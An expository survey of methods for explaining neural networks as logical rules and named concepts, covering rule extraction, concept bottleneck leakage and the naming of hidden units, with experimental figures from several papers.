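They tested the method on four tasks: predicting whether intensive-care patients survive, whether a country is an electoral democracy, whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and which of 200 species a bird belongs to. Agreement is the share of unseen examples on which the formula gives the same answer as the network it came from.

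| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Terms in the formula | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 79.1% | 77.8% | 3.5 | 79.1% |
| Democracies | 94.5% | 94.5% | 3.1 | 90.9% |
| Odd or even | 99.8% | 99.7% | 50 | 99.6% |
| Birds | 93.0% | 93.1% | 3.7 | 99.9% |

The networks lose almost no accuracy by concentrating on a few concepts, and three of the four sets of formulas are very short. The 50 terms for digits come from five rules, one for each odd digit (or each even digit), and each rule mentions all ten digits.

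The patients are the difficult case, because the formula gets the network's decision wrong for about one in five of them. Patients in the same row of the table can differ in features that the table leaves out but the network can still use. A concept with a score of 0.4, for example, is missing from the table but still enters the calculation at 40% of its strength. Rounding also hides differences, since 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "yes". Missing rows are probably not the main reason for the errors, because a table over four concepts has only 16 rows, and even a modest data set is likely to fill most of them.

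An ordinary decision tree predicts the patients' survival with 77.5% accuracy, slightly below the network's, but its rules have a higher F1 score than the network's formula (69.2% against 66.9%). So the formula doesn't keep the network's extra accuracy. Its main advantage is that it is about 19 times shorter than the tree's rules.

Short formulas can also be implausible. Ciravegna and colleagues list among their best formulas one that predicts death exactly when a patient has had a stroke, is old and does not have atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Taken literally, the formula implies that nobody dies without having had a stroke. It came from a related design that drops weak input concepts halfway through training. When they used the same design to explain a separate network for the same task, one of the best formulas required atrial fibrillation to be present. A doctor could reject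 either formula, but couldn't tell whether the mistake was in the network or only in the formula.

The same design produced the formula that a digit is even if it is not one, three, five, seven or nine. This is correct for the data because every image contains a digit. For a photograph of a cat, with all ten digit concepts off, the formula would output "even".

Disagreement between a formula and a network can be a useful warning. Ciravegna and colleagues slightly altered bird photographs to mislead a classifier that predicted both species and attributes such as wing colour. They rejected any image whose predicted species and attributes broke the formulas learned from clean photographs. This made the classifier considerably more reliable under attack.

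### Reading each hidden unit separately

Explanations of the $\psi$ network, an earlier member of the same family, do use its hidden units. Each unit keeps only a few inputs, usually two to nine, so it has a small truth table and a short formula. Substituting these formulas into one another, layer by layer, gives a formula for the output in terms of the network's inputs. For XOR, one hidden unit might learn "$x_1$ but not $x_2$", another "$x_2$ but not $x_1$", and the output unit their OR.

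In practice, the formulas matched the networks badly, even though this seems like the better explanation because it accounts for every step. The table compares them with the design that drops weak inputs and doesn't interpret its hidden units.

| Task | Agreement when every hidden unit is read | Agreement when only inputs and output are read |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 51.6% | 88.4% |
| Democracies | 69.7% | 94.7% |
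| Odd or even | 65.7% | 99.8% |
| Birds | 77.3% | 95.2% |

Ciravegna and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to severe pruning, which limits what a $\psi$ network can learn. But its accuracy was within three percentage points of the other design's on all four tasks, so the networks worked reasonably well. Rounding inside the network is a more likely cause. Suppose two hidden units both have the value 0.55, and the next unit switches on if their sum exceeds 1.2. The sum is 1.1, so the unit stays off. The formula rounds both values to 1, which makes the sum 2 and switches the unit on. Such errors can occur at every hidden layer, whereas the other design rounds only the inputs and the output. Ciravegna and colleagues recommend using few hidden layers in a $\psi$ network, because merging the rules causes problems in deeper ones.

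### Extracting rules layer by layer

Researchers tried to turn trained networks into rules long before deep learning. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the earliest methods, KT, which searches for combinations of inputs that are enough to switch a unit on. It does this for each layer and then rewrites the rules to remove the hidden units. A rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off or ignore it, so $n$ yes-or-no inputs give $3^n$ combinations to search. KT reduces this to $2^n$ by using the sign of each weight, but for 20 inputs that is still about a million combinations per unit.

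Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik faced a version of this problem in the early 1990s with *knowledge-based networks*. These start as an expert's rules, which training corrects by adjusting the weights. After training, the units no longer compute clean ANDs and ORs, so even someone who wrote the original rules needs a separate method to recover the corrected ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, Towell and Shavlik's method groups similar weights, gives each group its average weight, removes unimportant groups and retrains the network. It then produces rules of the form "if at least $M$ of these $N$ conditions hold". Such a rule can be much shorter than a DNF, which needs 252 rules to express "at least five of these ten".

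*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended layer-by-layer extraction to deep networks. It trains decision trees to describe the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then that layer in terms of the one before, until it reaches the inputs. Substituting these descriptions into each other multiplies the number of rules, as unfolding does.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces a method, ECLAIRE, that avoids this multiplication. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's values. It then takes each rule's whole condition, such as "these two units are high", marks which training examples satisfy it, and learns new rules that predict those marks directly from the inputs. To produce an answer, it pools these new rules from all the layers and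 takes a majority vote. Because no layer's rules pass through another layer's, the rule counts add up instead of multiplying.

The first test used points with ten random coordinates between 0 and 1. Each point's label was the XOR of its first two coordinates, each rounded to 0 or 1. The network had three hidden layers.

| Method | Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree without the network | 1 (with no conditions) | 52.6% |
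| DeepRED, with a newer tree learner | 9,150 | 87.3% |
| ECLAIRE | 87 | 91.8% |
| The network itself | – | 96.6% |

The tree fails because neither coordinate predicts anything alone, which is also why parity is hard for greedy learners. Rules are easier to find in the network's hidden layers because those layers have already combined the two coordinates. The hidden layers can therefore help a program find an explanation even if nobody reads them.

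Still, four rules would be enough to state both answers, so ECLAIRE's 87 are far from the simplest description. On a particle physics problem with a five-layer network, it needed about 1,485 rules. Zhang and colleagues would call such a list interpretable, since they apply the word even to the source code of Linux, but few people could use it. On a task of recognising 26 letters, ECLAIRE's rules were right 55.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the network and 63.1% for a decision tree that didn't use the network.

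### Choosing one layer

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) looks in a single layer for units that distinguish one class from the others, avoiding both substitution and a separate set of rules for every layer. For each unit, it finds the threshold with the highest *purity*, which is the share of the class above the threshold plus the share of everything else below it, so a perfect unit scores 2. The best units become yes-or-no conditions, and their combinations on the training examples give a DNF, which a decision tree then shortens. The method describes the conditions in terms of the inputs only after these steps.

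On the XOR problem, their method needed about 11 rules, while CGXplain, an intermediate method from 2023, needed fewer than four and was more accurate. The more ambitious test used a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It had 66 million parameters and sorted tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules for units in the last layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the network itself, but rules for units in the first layer were only 38.92% accurate.

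The match is impressive, but the rules for the last layer are about hidden units, and there are 114 of them across the four emotions. To find out what the units respond to, Geng and colleagues hid words and checked whether a rule switched off. The main rule for sadness depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression" in the last layer, but mostly on common words such as "the" and "of" in the first.

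Rules based on these words had an F1 score of 0.50 for sadness, against 0.30 for an existing dictionary of emotional words. The network is right four times out of five across all four emotions. F1 for one emotion isn't directly comparable with accuracy over all four, but the words seem to leave out much of the information in the hidden units. Even equal accuracy wouldn't show that the rules and the network make the same mistakes.

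### Two networks with the same formula

A formula for the output doesn't show how the network computes it. In the $\psi$ network for XOR, each hidden unit detected one of the two cases where exactly one input is on. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) trained another small network on XOR, which solves it differently. One unit in its first hidden layer roughly counts the inputs that are on. Its value is 0.22 when both are off, 0.70 or 0.75 when one is on, and 0.92 when both are on. A unit in the next layer separates the middle values from the extremes, which determines the output.

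Both networks produce the same truth table and so the same DNF. This formula is enough to predict their outputs for yes-or-no inputs. But the networks could behave differently when an input is half on, and the formula doesn't show this.

Trieu and Son could see the counting unit because their method keeps a rule for each relevant condition on a hidden unit instead of substituting it away. The resulting logic program grows only in proportion to the network. On the ten-coordinate XOR problem, the program reached up to 94% accuracy, close to the 96.3% of the network it came from. When the label depended on three coordinates instead of two, the networks scored 90% to 92%, but the programs only 81% to 83%. These networks had just one hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on deeper ones.

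Trieu and Son acknowledge that such programs can be hard to inspect by eye and suggest analysing them by computer. They counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules and found that only a few units mattered much. A new network with ten hidden units instead of 128 was just as accurate.

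## Can deeper units be given meanings of their own?

People use the word "grandparent" without going through the four combinations of mothers and fathers it covers. If a word fitted a unit ten layers up equally well, a reader could use the unit without working through its definition, and the definition's length would hardly matter. Researchers either train units to match words that people chose in advance, or train the network first and then look for words to describe its units.

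### Training a unit to match a label

A concept bottleneck starts with named concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two functions. An encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into a list of concept values, $\hat c = g(x)$, and a final layer $f$ predicts the answer from those values alone, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. The training data must contain labels for both the concepts and the answer. In CUB, a standard set of bird photographs, the answer is one of 200 species and the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes.

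We can train the two functions separately on the true labels, or train $f$ on the values that $g$ produces. We can also train them together by minimising

$$\lambda \times \text{(error on the concepts)} + \text{(error on the answer)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how firmly the units are tied to their labels. At $\lambda = 0$ the units are not tied to their labels, and the network is an ordinary one.

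The encoder can be any depth. A unit for "yellow beak" might come after 50 layers of weighted sums, and nobody could write down its definition in terms of pixels, but a reader doesn't need that definition if the label is right. Logic Explained Networks also depend on the labels being right when they take their input concepts from a separate image network.

### When a unit carries more than its label

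Suppose half of all toys are green and half are balls, independently of each other, and the answer is "on" for any toy that is green or a ball. After joint training, the unit labelled "green" might have a value of 0.9 for green toys, 0.4 for balls of other colours and 0.1 for everything else. Rounding the value at 0.5 correctly separates green toys from the rest. But the final layer can get the answer from this unit alone by checking whether its value is above 0.25.

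This is called *leakage*, and it causes trouble when someone tries to correct the network. For a yellow ball, the "green" unit has a value of 0.4 and the answer is correctly on. A user who sees that the ball isn't green might set the unit to 0, which would wrongly switch the answer off.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so training can hide that information in the value for the grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also changes the hidden information about spread. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a network that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball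 team in the concept "young".

Concept accuracy can't reveal any of this, since the "green" unit above scores 100%. Parisini and colleagues instead measure how much a unit tells us about the answer, and subtract how much the true concept would tell us. For concept $i$, their concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\bigl(I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y),\ 0\bigr)}{H(y)},$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer in bits and $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing the concept reduces it. For the toys, $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether a toy is really green removes 0.31 of them, or 38%. The leaky unit removes all of them, so its score is 0.62. A second score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. If the "ball" unit is clean, that score is 0.41 for this pair, because the "green" unit also carries information about which toys are balls.

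In one experiment, two networks identified every concept and answer correctly on a set of synthetic images. When the researchers replaced all the concept values with the true ones, the network with $\lambda = 0.1$ did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts, but the accuracy of the network with $\lambda = 0.01$ was 67 percentage points lower. Across eight settings, the correlation between the CTL score and this kind of drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never to zero, and above about 10, either the networks began to do poorly on the task or leakage rose again.

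Designers can prevent leakage by training the two halves separately and rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the final layer. They often don't, because the leaked information is useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that many designs deliberately give the final layer a second route to information from the input, and that removing this route can greatly reduce accuracy. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of one number. They are more accurate than plain bottlenecks, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they may be less interpretable, because a vector can hold more unlabelled information.

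*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL scores that fit this, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, though each comes from a single training run. The lowest score, 0.002, was for a design whose concepts leaked little because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from them. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model's predictions depend on its concepts.

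*CBM-Bench* (2026) adds a purity score, which measures whether each true concept matches one unit much better than any other. In mostly synthetic tests, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025) found that leakage depends heavily on the number of features and concepts.

The number of concepts matters in designs that get their concepts from text. These use a model such as CLIP, which turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores a concept by how well the two lists align. Suppose an embedding has 512 numbers. Scores for 512 phrases then give 512 linear equations, and unless some of them are redundant, we can solve them to recover the whole image embedding. The final layer can therefore do anything it could have done with the raw embedding, even if the phrases are random words from a dictionary. *Concept Flow Models*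 (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes a network of this type that may recognise cats partly by "body paint" and "doors".

### Concepts above other concepts

An ordinary bottleneck has one layer of named units. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 have more than one, but not all of them define the higher concepts from the lower ones.

Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own small set of concepts. An image might first go towards "animal" with probability 0.9 and then towards "cat" with probability 0.8, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.72. Concepts about car doors belong to another branch and have little influence on the choice between kinds of cat. Wang and Paschke report the same accuracy as a flat bottleneck, and less leakage because each prediction uses fewer concepts. Depth helps only up to a point, and they prune the tree because very deep trees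 split the concepts into groups too small to separate the classes well.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with two levels of concepts, general ones for "dog" and specific ones for "Tibetan mastiff". Fifty raters compared its explanations of 35 images with those of a single-level bottleneck. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how well the explanations helped them understand the classification, giving the two-level network 3.39 and the single-level one 2.85. The two-level network was also more accurate on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, at 75.5% against 72.0%. Giving the single-level bottleneck the same number of concepts raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

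Both designs compute every concept directly from the image embedding, without using other concepts as inputs. "Fur" and "black and white fur" are computed separately, so the levels can contradict each other. On ImageNet, the specific class that Xie and colleagues' network predicted belonged to the general class it predicted in 84.4% of cases. A mismatch would be, for example, labeling the same animal a golden retriever and a cat. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly measures how often a general concept, such as "building", is on when a more specific one, such as "school", is on. The paper's design scored more than twice as high as an ordinary bottleneck when both could use only very few concepts.

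Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) do compute a parent concept from its sub-concepts in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*. They start with a network trained on broad labels such as "contains vegetables" and search its concept vectors for recurring patterns, which may correspond to sub-concepts such as "contains onions" or "contains carrots". They then train a new network in which the parent's value depends on the largest value among its sub-concepts. If "contains apples" has a value of 0.7 and "contains pears" has 0.6, the estimate for "contains fruit" is about 0.7. The network averages this with a second estimate based on sub-concepts that can occur only when the parent is absent.

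Taking the largest value is a form of OR. It avoids the double counting we saw in the product formulas, since two copies of a concept at 0.9 still give 0.9, but it requires a complete list of children. If nobody has found a sub-concept for bananas, a picture of bananas should give a low value for "contains fruit". Training on the parent's labels would then push some other unit, perhaps "apples", to switch on for bananas. The list may well be incomplete, because Hill and colleagues kept only the discovered patterns that matched a prepared list of concepts or that they had selected for a user study.

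For the patterns that were kept, the new units scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on five data sets. The score is how often a unit gives a higher value to a picture with the concept than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy on the main task stayed within two percentage points of the original network's.

The follow-up, *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), adds a third level, such as "red apple" below "apple" below the broad label. On rendered pictures of kitchens, the only data with labels for all three levels, the units scored almost as well for the third level (0.79) as for the second (0.80). However, this network no longer calculates a parent's value from its children, but from the parent's own vector. A "red apple" is also much easier to name than a late unit in a logical network, because it is a narrower case of "apple", whereas the late unit combines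 concepts that may be unrelated.

### Rules between named concepts

The design most similar to a deep logical network is by Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*. An image network predicts a few source concepts. Learned rules then define the other concepts, and further rules can build on those. For example, a rule might define "danger in front" as true if "pedestrian present" is true. Each rule is an AND in which each of the other concepts is required, forbidden or irrelevant. The network learns an order for the concepts and lets a rule use only earlier ones, so no definition can be circular. It also rounds each concept before passing it on, which removes one way for leakage to occur.

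Since every node has a label, a reader can understand each rule without unfolding it. If a person corrects "pedestrian present", the network also recalculates everything that depends on it. Debot and colleagues report concept accuracy similar to that of networks with no rules. On a task about adding handwritten digits, they supplied rules defining 18 concepts in terms of ten others, and the network kept its accuracy with far fewer labels.

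The rules don't fully define a concept, though. Each concept has several, and a neural network, the selector, chooses among them for each image using the earlier concepts and an unnamed vector from the image. Suppose "danger in front" has two rules, one that is on when a pedestrian is present and one that is on when none is. By choosing between them, the selector can produce either answer for any image. Debot and colleagues prove that two rules per concept are enough to represent any yes-or-no classifier, whatever the concepts are. That flexibility comes from the selector, which nobody can read, so for a single image we can see which rule was applied but not why the selector chose it.

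### Are the names in a logical model any better?

Labels don't affect the computation in a logical network. If we replaced "green", "ball" and every other name with random strings, the network would give the same answers, but its definitions would be about as hard to read as a table of weights. Arguably, logical and probabilistic models owe much of their reputation for clarity to such names. Interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world, and working out what an unnamed node stands for is no easier in a logical model than in a neural network. Neural networks may even have an advantage, because an unlabelled neuron doesn't give people the false impression that they understand it.

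The argument is right about names, but structure is more informative than the argument implies. Even with meaningless names, anyone can see from $r$ = $p$ AND $q$ that $r$ needs both $p$ and $q$. Establishing that a unit with a thousand weighted inputs needs two particular ones takes real work.

Labels also usually have a source. A column headed "heavy", for example, may contain readings from a scale that someone can test. In a logical network with rounded weights, the definitions of deeper units preserve this connection to the source. If "green" and "ball" are correct, then "green AND ball" detects green balls, and the same holds for a unit in the tenth layer. In a concept bottleneck, only the training examples connect the label to the pixels, and leakage shows that this connection can be weak.

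But a definition guarantees only that a deep unit has a correct meaning, not that anyone has put that meaning into words. People can name the nodes of a ten-node diagram, but nobody will name a billion, and a billion labelled nodes would still be too many to follow. A logical model that needs ten nodes for a task where a neural network needs ten thousand is plainly easier to interpret, but the difference hardly matters when the counts are a billion and a trillion. Names can also become wrong, as programmers know from variables that no longer hold what their names suggest because someone changed the code.

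### Finding names after training

Programs that invent concepts have to name them. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns rules for simple games from recordings of a trained player. In one game, where the player has to avoid an enemy, the program invented a concept called InvP1. It is defined as an OR of four narrow ranges that together cover enemy distances from 0.04 to 0.08. Sha and colleagues interpret this as a safe distance for jumping.

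"Distance" comes from the definition, but "safe" is a claim about what happens in the game. Some evidence supports it, since the program used InvP1 in its rules for jumping and averaged 13.7 points, slightly more than human players. But the score depends on all the rules together, so it doesn't test this particular name.

InvP1 is one step away from the features, so a person can name it by reading four lines. That isn't practical for a long list of rules with many invented concepts. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using language models to suggest names. It notes that unnamed concepts make programs harder to understand and debug, and that no existing system seemed to name them automatically. A language model can read a long definition faster than a person can, but it can also produce a plausible name that is wrong.

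In their first paper, Hill and colleagues used CLIP to name the sub-concepts they had discovered in ImageNet, then asked 20 people whether the names fitted. For comparison, they included random words and random images.

| Question | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the name an example of the parent concept, or the same thing? | 67.9% | 27.4% | 4.8% |
| The same question with a random word | 4.0% | 91.3% | 4.7% |
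| Does an image that has the sub-concept show what the name describes? | 54.8% | 38.7% | 6.5% |
| The same question with a random image | 0.9% | 97.9% | 1.2% |

The names are far better than chance, but nearly two in five judgements were that the image didn't show what the name described. Names fitted the parent concept more often than they fitted the images. This calls for caution, because a name that suits its place in a hierarchy is easy to believe even if the unit responds to something else.

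The test also covers only one kind of error. It checked whether the name applied to images that had the sub-concept, so it couldn't detect a name that also applied to images without it. In the experiment with family relations, the students who called "ancestor" "related" made the kind of mistake this test would miss. Their name was true of every pair the program accepted, but also of many that it rejected. A proper test of a name needs examples with and without the sub-concept, preferably including near misses.

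A logical network allows a stricter check of a unit's name if someone can write that name as a formula over the input features. A SAT solver can then search for an input where the formula and the unit disagree, and one such input is enough to reject the name. This search is hard in the worst case. The check doesn't work for names like "safe", which nobody has defined in terms of the features.

### Which layers have units that match words?

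In image networks, words don't fit early units best, so depth doesn't always make units harder to interpret. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the image regions where each unit was most active with regions that people had labelled. Mu and Andreas later extended this method to formulas. Early layers mostly matched colours and textures, while deeper layers had more units that matched words for objects.

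A unit needed an overlap score of only 0.04 to match a concept. The unit that responded to sports fields would have counted as a bullring detector because it scored 0.05 for bullrings. With a threshold this low, the trend across layers is more believable than any single label.

Language models have given the opposite result. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 saw passages of text with a neuron's activity marked and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activity from the description alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activity. This is a much stricter test of a description than asking whether it sounds right. The scores were lower in later layers.

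The emotion network that Geng and colleagues studied looks more like the image networks, because its main rule for sadness depended mostly on common words in the first layer but on emotional words in the last.

These results are compatible if units are easier to describe when they are closer to something people have words for. In an image network, the early layers are close to pixels, which mean nothing on their own, while the last layers are close to outputs such as "dog" or "kitchen". The emotion network also ends in four ordinary words. GPT-2, however, starts with words and predicts the next one. Its later neurons may have more to do with what comes next than with the text so far, which is one possible reason why descriptions based on that text fit them badly.

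*Network Dissection* shows that a unit deep in a network can still match a word, but its networks start with pixels. Perreault and colleagues' networks start with features from a table, which already have names. *Network Dissection* doesn't show that such features become clearer as a network combines them.

### A short name for a long definition

A deeper unit can have a good name even though its definition is longer. For example, a network could use features such as "card 1 is a seven" to detect whether five playing cards form a full house, which is three cards of one rank and two of another.

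- The first layer has 130 ANDs, such as "cards 1 and 2 are both sevens".
- The second has ten ORs, such as "cards 1 and 2 have the same rank".
- The third has ten ANDs, one for each way to divide the hand into three cards and two. For cards 1, 2 and 3 against 4 and 5, it requires that 1 matches 2, 2 matches 3, and 4 matches 5.
- The fourth has one OR, "full house".

The last unit, "full house", needs 13 × 12 × 10 = 1,560 rules if it is written as a list with one rule for every arrangement of ranks. Yet anyone who plays poker understands the term immediately, and all 151 units have a short description in English. The condition "cards 1 and 2 are both sevens, or cards 3 and 5 are both kings" needs only two rules, but no word fits it. Depth made the definition of "full house" long, but it didn't determine whether a name existed.

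The name doesn't guarantee that the unit is right. Suppose training had left out one of the 130 ANDs, the one for "cards 2 and 5 are both kings". The last unit would then miss 24 of the 1,560 arrangements. We would still call it "full house", and testing it on random hands would reveal an error about once in 45,000 hands. The mistake is much easier to find in the second layer, where the line for "cards 2 and 5 have the same rank" would list 12 ranks instead of 13.
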